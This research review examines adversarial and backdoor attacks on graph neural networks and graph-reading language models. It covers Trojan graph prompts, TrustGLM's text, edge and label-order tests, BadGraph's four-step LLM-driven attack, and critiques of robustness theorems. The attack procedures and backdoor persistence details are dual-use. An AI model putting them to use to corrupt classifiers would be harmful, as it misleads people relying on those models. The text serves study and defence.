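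Further tuning weakens TGPA but does not remove it. Xue and colleagues report that DTGBA keeps an acceptable success rate after fine-tuning or pruning. They also built a more persistent version by adding random noise to the prompt and deleting random nodes and edges during training.

A user with labelled data can deal with a supplied Trojan prompt more directly by discarding it and tuning a new one, since TGPA and DTGBA leave the encoder clean. This does not work against CrossBA, whose victims had already tuned their own prompts on clean data. They would have to replace or retrain the encoder, and Lyu and colleagues left out defences that train the encoder because prompt users normally keep it frozen. With Krait, a new prompt helps only if the user also checks the training data for the altered nodes, which have false labels and could number only two on Cora.

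## Tests of language models that read graphs

A GraphLLM uses a language model to classify nodes that contain text, such as articles that cite one another. The language model writes the label itself, unlike the one in GraphCLIP, which the dual-trigger backdoor targets. Developers usually freeze the language model and train a small network, called a projector, that connects it to the graph.

### What the model receives

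The input for a node consists of its text, a learned encoding of its neighbourhood, and an instruction that lists the candidate labels. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGLM*, write it as

Z(i) = (h(1), …, h(k), x(1), …, x(m)),

where each h is a vector for one of node i's neighbours and each x is the vector of a token in the text or the instruction. The projector turns the graph vectors into vectors that the language model can process like those of words. They work like a soft prompt, except that they come from the graph and differ from node to node.

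One article in the Cora citation network has the title "A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation". Suppose its correct topic is "Neural Networks", one of seven in the list. An attacker can change:

- **the text**, by replacing "Performs" with "Executes";
- **the edges**, by removing a link to another article on blind separation and adding one to an article on genetic programming;
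- **the instruction**, by moving "Neural Networks" from third place in the list to fourth.

The article's topic stays the same in all three cases. The changes are separate in the data, but they can mix inside the model because a node's text also affects the vectors that encode the neighbourhood.

TrustGLM tests three GraphLLMs. LLaGA arranges the node and a sample of its neighbours in a fixed-length sequence, where each position stands for a place in the neighbourhood. GraphPrompter runs a GNN over the neighbourhood and gives the language model the result and the node's text. GraphTranslator also uses a GNN to encode the node, then translates the encoding for the language model.

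### Word replacement

The six data sets are three citation networks (Cora, Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv) and three networks of Amazon products (OGB-Products, Computers and Sports). Zhang, Sheng and colleagues ran the text and edge attacks on the three citation networks and OGB-Products.

The two word-replacement attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, need only the model's predicted label. They start from an altered text that the model misclassifies, then bring it closer to the original while keeping the prediction wrong. The researchers attacked a tenth of the nodes that each model had labelled correctly. The success rate is the share of these nodes whose predicted label changed.

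| Data set | LLaGA, clean accuracy | TextHoaxer success | GraphPrompter, clean accuracy | TextHoaxer success | GraphTranslator, clean accuracy | TextHoaxer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.82% | 46.77% | 67.71% | 38.70% | 24.54% | 16.12% |
| Pubmed | 89.02% | 29.42% | 94.35% | 23.50% | 64.10% | 20.96% |
| OGB-Products | 73.08% | 37.44% | 79.98% | 25.49% | 24.56% | 15.21% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 73.20% | 27.27% | 72.68% | 31.37% | 15.40% | 8.46% |

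HLBB succeeded on 16.0–34.8% of nodes with LLaGA, 14.0–32.2% with GraphPrompter and 7.8–24.2% with GraphTranslator.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues attribute GraphTranslator's low rates to a stronger reliance on the graph. They cite 24.19% on Cora and 15.21% on Products under TextHoaxer, but their table lists the 24.19% under HLBB.

A more serious problem is that GraphTranslator labelled only 15–25% of nodes correctly on three of the four data sets. The few nodes it got right may be easy cases that it would still label correctly after more editing. On Pubmed, where it was reasonably accurate, the attack success rate was only 2.5 points lower than for GraphPrompter. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that using the graph protects a model from text attacks.

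### Targeted and global edge attacks

Nettack changes the edges around one target node at a time. PRBCD, a gradient method, has a local version that does the same and a global version that produces a single altered graph for all the test nodes. Querying a language model for every possible flip would take a lot of compute, so Zhang, Sheng and colleagues chose the flips using a substitute GNN. The table gives accuracy under attack, except for Nettack on OGB-Arxiv, which has no result.

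| Data set | LLaGA, Nettack | LLaGA, PRBCD local | LLaGA, PRBCD global | GraphPrompter, Nettack | GraphPrompter, PRBCD local | GraphPrompter, PRBCD global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50.00% | 62.18% | 74.91% | 60.52% | 60.52% | 64.94% |
| Pubmed | 56.57% | 78.35% | 81.85% | 94.14% | 94.19% | 94.30% |
| OGB-Products | 30.16% | 62.44% | 63.46% | 77.78% | 78.66% | 79.20% |
| OGB-Arxiv | – | 66.26% | 45.72% | – | 69.58% | 70.84% |

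On Products, LLaGA lost 59% of its clean score under Nettack, while GraphPrompter lost less than 3%. GraphTranslator's clean score on Products was already low, and it fell by about 24% under each of the three attacks.

Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attribute the difference to how each model encodes a node. A false edge changes which articles appear in LLaGA's sequence, while GraphPrompter still has the node's unaltered text. In their own test, MetaAttack changed 10% of the edges in Pubmed after training. Accuracy fell from 90% to 73% for LLaGA and from 90% to 77% for GraphPrompter, a much smaller gap between the two models than in TrustGLM.

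They also found a weakness specific to LLaGA. When a node has too few neighbours to fill its sequence, LLaGA puts placeholders in the empty positions. An attacker can add edges that replace these placeholders with unrelated, highly connected nodes. On Cora, this attack reduced accuracy from 89% to 30%.

GraphPrompter may score highly under edge attack only because it makes little use of edges. Testing it with all edges removed would settle this. If its clean accuracy hardly changed, its robustness would be what Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness, since it would also ignore edges that carry real evidence.

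### Changes to the label list

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues shuffled the list of labels, added labels from related data sets, or added labels from an unrelated field, such as "Car Electronics" in a list of research topics. In the main tests, the added labels doubled the length of the list and came before the original ones. GraphPrompter has no label list for OGB-Arxiv.

| Data set | GraphPrompter, original | Shuffled | Unrelated labels added | LLaGA, original | Shuffled | Unrelated labels added |
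|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67.71% | 53.14% | 60.33% | 87.82% | 87.45% | 87.27% |
| Pubmed | 94.35% | 94.57% | 93.38% | 89.02% | 87.65% | 85.52% |
| OGB-Arxiv | – | – | – | 73.20% | 69.58% | 72.62% |
| OGB-Products | 79.98% | 63.66% | 34.20% | 73.08% | 73.42% | 67.30% |
| Computers | 78.31% | 57.78% | 20.89% | 87.41% | 81.85% | 77.70% |
| Sports | 91.99% | 78.86% | 66.86% | 91.32% | 83.08% | 82.16% |

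Related labels lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy to 45.92% on Products and 52.40% on Cora. They never lowered LLaGA's score by more than 7.5% of its clean value. Some of GraphPrompter's new answers may have been reasonable, because a label from a neighbouring field can suit an article just as well as the original label. Shuffling the list avoids this problem because the correct answer does not depend on the order of the labels.

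Much of the damage seems to come from the position of the unrelated labels. When they came after the original labels, GraphPrompter scored 69.26% on Computers and 73.74% on Products, compared with 20.89% and 34.20% when they came first. The prompts contained the same labels both times, so confusion about their meaning cannot explain the gap. The model had probably learned to associate answers with positions in the label list, which never changed during training. On Cora, however, unrelated labels did slightly more harm at the end of the list.

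Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used shuffling as a test of formatting rather than as an adversarial attack. They tried one random order from a fixed seed and did not search for a harmful one, so their result may be better or worse than that of a typical shuffle. An attacker who can only add articles to the network also cannot reorder the label list. Shuffling would become an attack if an adversary with access to the instruction searched for the worst order. Cora's seven labels have 5,040 possible orders, few enough to try them all on a sample of nodes. Even without an attacker, a model that loses a quarter of its score when a developer rearranges the list has a practical defect.

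### Defences in TrustGLM

To defend against text attacks, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues added successfully attacked training examples to the training data. Against edge attacks, they used adversarial training, which shifts the vectors entering LLaGA's projector or GraphPrompter's GNN in a harmful direction, in one or several steps. Against attacks on label lists, they shuffled the labels or added extra ones at random during training. The table gives results on Cora.

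| Defence and test | Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked texts, TextHoaxer | GraphPrompter | 67.71% | not reported | 41.51% | 49.82% |
| Attacked texts, TextHoaxer | LLaGA | 87.82% | not reported | 46.74% | 67.88% |
| One-step training, Nettack | GraphPrompter | 67.71% | 72.69% | 60.52% | 62.55% |
| One-step training, Nettack | LLaGA | 87.82% | 88.75% | 50.00% | 47.60% |
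| Multi-step training, Nettack | GraphPrompter | 67.71% | 70.66% | 60.52% | 66.05% |
| Multi-step training, Nettack | LLaGA | 87.82% | 88.19% | 50.00% | 36.53% |
| Shuffled lists, shuffling | GraphPrompter | 67.71% | 69.19% | 53.14% | 69.93% |
| Shuffled lists, shuffling | LLaGA | 87.82% | 88.56% | 87.45% | 89.48% |
| Unrelated labels, the same | GraphPrompter | 67.71% | 69.19% | 60.33% | 69.37% |
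| Unrelated labels, the same | LLaGA | 87.82% | 88.93% | 87.27% | 89.11% |

Adversarial training made LLaGA more vulnerable to Nettack, probably because small shifts in a vector do not resemble replacing one neighbour with another. Both models performed considerably worse on Products after one-step training.

Training on shuffled lists worked much better, nearly closing the gap in accuracy between the original and shuffled orders on every data set. However, GraphPrompter's accuracy with the original order fell from 91.99% to 86.00% on Sports and from 78.31% to 74.22% on Computers. This suggests that part of its earlier accuracy depended on each label's position in the list.

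### A language model as the attacker

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, present BadGraph, which uses a language model to alter a node's text and edges together. The attacker has no access to the target model:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node and finds the five nodes least similar to the target.
2. The language model removes the target's edge to its most closely related neighbour and adds an edge to the least related of the five.
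3. The language model picks a keyword from the new neighbour's title that indicates its category.
4. It rewrites the target's title to include this keyword, keeping some of the original words.

For the article on blind separation, the least related candidate was "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming". The false edge and the new keyword both associate the article with genetic algorithms. With DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, the queries cost about $0.0009 per node.

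The targets were two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B, and GNNs with several kinds of text features. The language models received the node and its neighbourhood as ordinary text, which is a simpler design than a GraphLLM because it has no projector. The table gives accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 and for GCN, a standard GNN, which used features from the sentence encoder SBERT.

| Target | Clean | Text changed | Edges changed | Both changed |
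|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 87.11% | 80.15% | 78.07% | 56.00% |
| GCN, Products | 87.26% | 86.36% | 84.04% | 77.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Cora | 71.85% | 25.55% | 67.03% | 17.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Arxiv | 64.60% | 44.30% | 55.55% | 22.90% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Products | 77.10% | 60.20% | 75.20% | 55.80% |

Changing both text and edges did more damage than changing either alone. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) reports the same for most combinations of text and edge attacks made before training. The attack on DeepSeek-V3 also worked when other models wrote the changes. Its accuracy on Cora was 17.03% with changes written by Llama 4 and 19.25% with changes written by Qwen-Plus. RUNG, a defence that prunes suspicious edges, did not stop BadGraph either. The accuracy of a GNN with this defence and SBERT features fell from 85.45% to 35.11% on Cora.

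These results exaggerate the targets' weakness because step 4, like the rewriting in the dual-trigger backdoor, can change the correct answer. Its prompt is for the title of a new paper that fits the other category, and on Cora the title is the only text the model gets. Chen and colleagues did not have people label the rewritten titles.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *S-GAP* that BadGraph was less effective against trained GraphLLMs. It changed 15.63–42.50% of correct answers from LLaGA and two similar models, RGLM and TEA-GLM. The tests limited how far the new text could differ from the old, which may partly explain the lower rates. When the attacker could only add a node and not edit the target, BadGraph's success rate was 0.14–8.42%. The paper's own attack, also called S-GAP, repeatedly revises its plan using a substitute GNN's confidence. It succeeded on 23.45–56.89% of targets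 when it could edit them, but on at most 12.69% when it could only add a node. The danger therefore depends largely on whether an attacker can rewrite the article being classified.

### Dependence on text and edges

A larger loss under text attack does not by itself prove that a model depends more on text. TrustGLM searched for text attacks that caused errors in the GraphLLM itself, but its edge attacks were chosen for the errors they caused in a substitute model. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that text attacks are the most effective across models, but LLaGA's lowest score came from an edge attack on three of the four data sets. Since the edge attacks had less access to the model, this is good evidence that LLaGA depends heavily on edges. The paper describes LLaGA as reliant on text in one place and on the graph in another. Both descriptions are partly right, because edges determine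 which nodes enter LLaGA's sequence and text supplies their features.

The models also differed when S-GAP tested text and edge changes separately. On Cora, changing only the edges succeeded on 27.10% of targets with LLaGA, and changing only the text succeeded on 15.48%. With TEA-GLM, the rates were 8.29% for edges and 41.71% for text. On Pubmed, text changes were slightly more effective than edge changes even against LLaGA.

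The clearest evidence that these models depend on text comes from changes that a reader cannot see. Olatunji and colleagues inserted control characters that leave the displayed text the same but alter the stored order of its letters, so the model receives badly scrambled text. They chose these changes for their effect on a translation task, without searching for classification errors. LLaGA's accuracy on Pubmed still fell from 90% to 28%, and GraphPrompter's from 90% to 42%, far below their scores under MetaAttack.

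In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on graphs absent from their training, preparing all the attacks without querying the models. Edge attacks lowered accuracy by 18.37% of the clean score for GNN-based models, 3.10% for language models that received the graph as text, and 2.45% for those that received it as vectors. Text attacks showed the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy by 8.28%, 21.19% and 20.27% respectively. An earlier benchmark, *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models(LLMs)* (2024), found that models that use language models were more robust to both kinds of attack than shallow models.

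ZeroGAR also found that stronger language models handled corrupted neighbourhoods better but were more sensitive to misleading text. Its text attack used a language model instructed to rewrite each article away from its predicted label while keeping the length and fluency, so some of the stronger models' changed answers may be correct for the rewritten text.

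## Mathematical results on perturbed prompts

A theorem covers every perturbation that meets its conditions, including those that no experiment has tried. Two recent papers on text derive upper bounds on how far a model's output can move when its input changes. For graphs, the GPromptShield and AGP papers each state that some prompt exists that undoes an attack.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

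A model's sensitivity to rewording can mean its response to a typical variant of the input or to the most harmful one. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define both. Let p(x) stand for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers for input x, and let D measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. Then

- average sensitivity = the average of D(p(x), p(x′)) over variants x′ drawn from a chosen distribution;
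- worst-case sensitivity = the largest D(p(x), p(x′)) over all permitted variants x′.

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a review, and 0.90, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.20 for four variants. With two labels, a simple choice for D is the absolute difference between the probability of "negative" for the review and for the variant, which gives 0, 0.02, 0 and 0.70. If the variants are equally common, the average sensitivity is 0.18 and the worst case is 0.70. If the fourth variant makes up only 1% of what users type, and the others are equally common, the average falls to about 0.01. The worst case stays at 0.70 because an attacker can send the fourth variant every time.

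The average can never exceed the worst case, so a limit on the worst case also limits the average, but not the other way round. Hiremath and Hiremath overlook this in their main theorem, where they first use worst-case sensitivity to bound the expected loss under the worst perturbation, then replace worst-case sensitivity with average sensitivity. The second bound does not follow, because average sensitivity may be much smaller than worst-case sensitivity.

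In these terms, Brittlebench's preset changes estimate an average, while attacks such as TextFooler give a lower limit on the worst case.

### Two prompts with the same meaning

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, bound how much the log-probability of the correct answer changes when one prompt replaces another with the same meaning. They choose a layer of the model and treat everything after it as a function of the hidden state h, the vector that layer computes. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts, Δh = h₁ − h₀, and g the gradient of the log-probability at h₀.

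1. A first-order Taylor expansion gives: change in log-probability = g · Δh + remainder.
2. If h₁ is close to h₀, the remainder is small, and they drop it.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the size of g · Δh is at most the length of g times the length of Δh.

The result is

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖, approximately.

If g = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and Δh = (3, 4), which has length 5, the change is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, exactly the bound. A fall of 2.5 in log-probability is large, since it would reduce a probability of 0.90 to 0.07. If Δh = (4, −3) instead, the length and the bound are the same, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A large change is therefore possible when the bound is high, but not guaranteed.

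The derivation assumes that the model is a smooth function of h and that the two hidden states are close. Liu and Chu justify the second assumption by saying that the prompts have similar meanings, but their measurements make it doubtful. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between hidden states rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Over such a distance, the log-probability may fall steeply even if it is almost flat at h₀. An exact bound would use the largest gradient anywhere on the line between h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

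They measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice data sets. The gradient generally shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew faster, so the bound rose. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. An image classifier they trained instead drew images of the same class together in most of its stages.

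This comparison uses two different measures of distance. The image classifier's vectors were all rescaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is only possible without rescaling. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.63 apart, and multiplying both by 50 makes them 31.6 apart without changing the angle between them. Some of the apparent separation may therefore just come from the vectors growing longer.

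### Testing the bound against measured sensitivity

Liu and Chu compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often a model's correctness depends on the template. The score is the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, averaged over questions. If a model answers a question correctly with 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.41. A question the model always gets wrong scores 0.

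Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore. However, each series has only two or three models, so another factor that varies with model size could produce the same pattern.

Liu and Chu obtained more direct evidence by intervening in the model. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state for one prompt with the hidden state for the other, which makes Δh zero, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5 4B on the ARC questions, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three quarters of the way through. The difference shrank in every model and data set they tested.

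The result supports the claim that differences in the hidden state cause differences in the output, but it also shows that the formula is incomplete. With Δh = 0, the bound at that layer is zero, yet a difference of at least 0.73 remained. The remaining difference must come from something that h does not include, presumably the vectors at other positions in the text, which later layers also use.

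The templates are another reason for caution. Some end with "Answer:", while others end with the last answer option. People would consider them equivalent, but a model that continues text is more likely to write a bare letter right after "Answer:". Liu and Chu found that, in all but two models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. Some of this variation may come from these format differences rather than fragile understanding.

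To test typos, the researchers changed up to three words per prompt by imitating keyboard slips. They compared the results with formatting changes, such as extra spaces or punctuation, and with paraphrases in which GPT-5.4 replaced the same number of words. In most cases, typos moved the hidden state furthest and paraphrases moved it least. The researchers attribute this to tokenization, since a typo breaks a word into different tokens while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

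The gradient in the bound is taken at the original prompt and is the same for every change, so the change that moves the hidden state furthest has the highest bound. In PromptRobust, adversarially chosen synonyms did more damage than typos, so this ranking does not show that typos cause the most wrong answers.

### Reasoning steps

When a model reasons in steps, an error in the question can affect each step both directly and through the step before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BOUNDS OF CHAIN-OF-THOUGHT ROBUSTNESS*, represent the question by a vector x and the model's state after step k by h(k). The state starts at h(0) = 0, and each step computes

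h(k) = f(h(k−1), x).

They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖.

They also assume that γ is less than 1 in a well-trained model, so a difference inherited from the previous step shrinks. If δ is the change to the question and e(k) the resulting change in h(k), then

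‖e(k)‖ ≤ γ‖e(k−1)‖ + C‖δ‖.

Applying this repeatedly leads to their bound after K steps:

‖e(K)‖ ≤ [Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)] · ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest possible ratio of ‖e(1)‖ to ‖δ‖. The first term is what remains of the initial disturbance. The second accumulates because every step uses the altered question again.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning steps lower the bound, but under their own definitions more steps raise it. The bound falls as the number of steps, K, grows only if A is greater than C/(1 − γ). The first step starts from 0 for both versions of the question, so the Lipschitz condition makes A at most C, which is less than C/(1 − γ) for any γ between 0 and 1.

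The function f(h, x) = 0.5h + x meets all the paper's conditions, with γ = 0.5 and C = 1. If a perturbation raises x by 1, h(1) rises by 1, h(2) by 1.5 and h(3) by 1.75, and the change approaches 2, so the effect grows with more steps. The paper's conclusion could hold if the original and perturbed versions started from very different states, but the paper sets both starting states to 0.

Their second conclusion is that even an infinitely long chain cannot remove the effect of a perturbation. As K grows, the bound approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ). If the final answer can tolerate a change of size R in the state, the bound guarantees the same answer for

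‖δ‖ ≤ R(1 − γ)/C.

An upper bound above zero does not prove that any effect remains, but the example shows that one can.

In their experiments, answers were generally more consistent when the reasoning had more steps. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters many different prompts for the same questions from the MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA benchmarks. They then measured output fluctuation, which is 0 when every prompt leads to the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. However, the stronger models tend to write longer chains, so their greater ability could explain the consistency.

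In a second experiment, the models were told to reason in exactly K steps, with K from 1 to 16. As K increased, fluctuation fell and then levelled off. This is better evidence that longer reasoning helps, although the models did not always follow the instruction. The theorem cannot explain the improvement, because its bound moves in the opposite direction.

### Vector lengths and the choice of prompt

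To find out what determines γ and C, Wang and colleagues analysed linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different positions. Let R(x) be the greatest length allowed for the question vector and R(h) the greatest length allowed for the state. They derive

- C ≤ η + τR(h)²;
- γ ≤ √(η² + 4τ²R(x)²R(h)²).

Here η is the share of the input that the layer passes on unchanged, and τ depends on the training data. Linear self-attention multiplies vectors together, so the same change to one vector has a larger effect when the others are long.

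The next table puts these limits into the formula for a very long chain, with the invented values η = 0.5 and τ = 0.1.

| R(x) | R(h) | Guaranteed tolerance for ‖δ‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77R |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60R |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40R |

Doubling the limit on the state weakens the guarantee more than doubling the limit on the question vector, because R(h) appears in both formulas. If either limit is large enough that the limit on γ reaches 1, the formula guarantees nothing. A bound of the same form holds for ordinary attention.

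Across all models and data sets combined, output fluctuation correlated with the length of the question vector (0.51) and the length of the state (0.23) in the experiments. Models differ in both typical vector length and consistency, so these correlations may partly reflect differences between models rather than an effect of length within one model.

Wang and colleagues also used the result to choose prompts. For each question, they ran every prompt in a pool from three prompt optimisers, multiplied the length of the question vector by the length of the final state, and used the prompt with the smallest product. The product is only a rough guide to the bound, because the last two rows of the table above have the same product, 2, but their guaranteed tolerances are 0.60R and 0.40R.

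The results are accuracy scores. The middle column gives the best result from the original prompt and the three optimisers.

| Model and benchmark | Average of the pool | Best single method | Smallest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 45.8% | 47.0% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 41.0% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 26.6% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH | 77.2% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
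| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 46.9% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 37.3% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

The method beat the best alternative in four cases and tied with it in two. The smallest gain, 0.2 points on the 500 MATH questions, equals one more correct answer. In all six cases, the method also beat the pool average, which is roughly what choosing a prompt at random would score, so the product seems to carry some information about which prompt will work.

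However, the test does not show that the chosen prompts are more robust. Wang and colleagues could not calculate output fluctuation because each method gives only one answer per question. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a full run of the model for every prompt in the pool. With about the same computation, a user could take a vote among all the answers, but the results do not include this comparison.

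### A prompt that cancels an edge attack

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AGP, prove their theorem for GIN, a type of GNN. Each GIN layer multiplies a node's own features by a self-weight and adds the features of its neighbours.

Let S be the clean aggregation matrix, which sets how much each node receives from itself and from every other node. With features X, the clean result is SX. An attacker changes the edges by E, so the matrix becomes M = S + E. A prompt P added to the features restores the clean result if

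M(X + P) = SX.

Since S = M − E, this is the same as

MX + MP = MX − EX,

and therefore MP = −EX. If M has an inverse, the solution is

P = −M⁻¹EX.

The layer's learned weights multiply both sides of the first equation in the same way, so they can stay as they are. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses this formula when the features are clean. If the features contain noise, the first prompt has to subtract that too. Their theorem uses a separate prompt at every layer because the false edges affect every layer.

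Song and colleagues use a single prompt at the input. Their theorem states that, "under certain assumptions", some multi-defence prompt makes the model's output on the attacked graph equal to its output on the clean one. This prompt is the product of a matrix that assigns defence vectors to nodes and a matrix that contains those vectors.

### Two nodes that an attacker joins

Take two isolated nodes with features 1 and 0, written (1, 0), and a self-weight of 1.5. The clean output is (1.5, 0). An attacker adds an edge between the nodes, so each also receives the other's feature:

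- M has rows (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5);
- E has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0);
- EX = (0, 1).

Without a prompt, the output becomes (1.5, 1). Lowering the second node's feature by 2/3 brings that node's output back to 0, but it also lowers the first node's output by 2/3, from 1.5 to 0.83. The formula for a correct prompt contains an inverse to account for these effects on neighbours.

The inverse of M has rows (1.2, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1.2), so

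P = −M⁻¹EX = (0.8, −1.2).

The features with the prompt are (1.8, −1.2), and the outputs are

- first node: 1.5 × 1.8 − 1.2 = 1.5;
- second node: 1.8 − 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.

The prompt has restored the clean output exactly.

If the self-weight is instead 1, the clean output is (1, 0), but after the attack both rows of M are (1, 1), so M is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Each node then outputs a + b, whatever the node features a and b are. No prompt can make the two outputs differ, so none can restore (1, 0).

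If a false edge A–C is added to the chain A–B–C, averaging gives every node the same value, so no prompt added to the features could undo the edge's effect.

Restoration is sometimes possible even when the matrix is singular. If both nodes had started with the feature 1, the clean output would have been (1, 1), and lowering each feature by 0.5 would restore it. But a nearly singular matrix can cause practical problems even though a solution exists. With a self-weight of 1.01, features of 1 and 0 require a prompt of about (49.8, −50.2), and a 1% error in either number would shift both outputs by about 0.5.

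The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses a matrix inverse, but their theorem doesn't require the matrix to be invertible. GIN's self-weight can be learned, and the example with a self-weight of 1 contradicts the theorem as stated. The example alone does not refute the theorem of Song and colleagues, whose assumptions may exclude singular matrices.

### Activation functions

GNN layers usually apply an activation function after combining the features. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. Zhang and colleagues leave activation functions out of their proof, but it is still valid because if a prompt at every layer restores the clean values before the activation function, the values after it are also clean.

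If a prompt is applied only at the input, activation functions can make it impossible to restore the clean output. Suppose the two nodes with a self-weight of 1.5 go through two layers, with ReLU between them and all learned weights equal to 1. The clean output is (1.5, 0) after the first layer and (2.25, 0) after the second. On the attacked graph, the second layer produces (2.25, 0) only if it receives (2.7, −1.8). ReLU cannot output negative numbers, so no prompt at the input can restore the clean output.

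A second prompt, added after ReLU, solves the problem. The first prompt restores (1.5, 0), and the second adds (1.2, −1.8) to give the required (2.7, −1.8). The input-only theorem of Song and colleagues can hold only if its assumptions rule out cases like this one.

### Knowing the attack and finding the prompt

The formula P = −M⁻¹EX requires E, the attacker's changes to the edges. A defender who knew E would not need a prompt, because they could remove the false edges and add back the missing ones. A defender who does not know E may be unable to determine the correct prompt from the attacked graph. The defender sees the same graph and features whether the edge between the two nodes is real or false, but the correct prompt is zero if the edge is real and (0.8, −1.2) if it is false.

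The theorems also allow prompts that the actual methods cannot always produce. In the two-node example, GPromptShield's filters treat both nodes alike because each has one neighbour, their similarity is the same measured from either node, and the same suspicious edge joins them. Both nodes therefore get the same prompt c, which gives outputs of 1.5 + 2.5c and 1 + 2.5c. These always differ by 0.5, so no value of c can restore the clean outputs, which differ by 1.5. Pruning the false edge would help, but that is a separate part of the defence.

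AGP computes each node's prompt from its current features, using a network that all nodes share. Suppose the graph contains a third node that also has the feature 1 but that the attacker leaves isolated. It needs a prompt of 0, while the attacked node with the same feature needs 0.8, but the shared network must give both the same prompt at the first layer. Later layers might compensate, since the two nodes' vectors will differ by then, but that would still fall short of the exact restoration at every layer that the proof describes.

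Even if a method can produce the right prompt, tuning may not find it. Tuning searches for a prompt that gives correct labels on the training examples, and many prompts can do this without restoring the clean output for other nodes or graphs.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments illustrates this gap. In their theory, a prompt at the input is enough if an attacker changes only the features, because it can subtract the noise before the first layer. They tested an input-only version of AGP under feature attack. On the HIV molecules, it scored 6.3 points lower than the version with prompts at every layer, and on BBBP, another molecular data set, it scored 5.6 points lower. They attribute the lower scores to the smaller number of learned parameters. The input-only version had evidently not learned an ideal prompt, which would have removed the noise completely.
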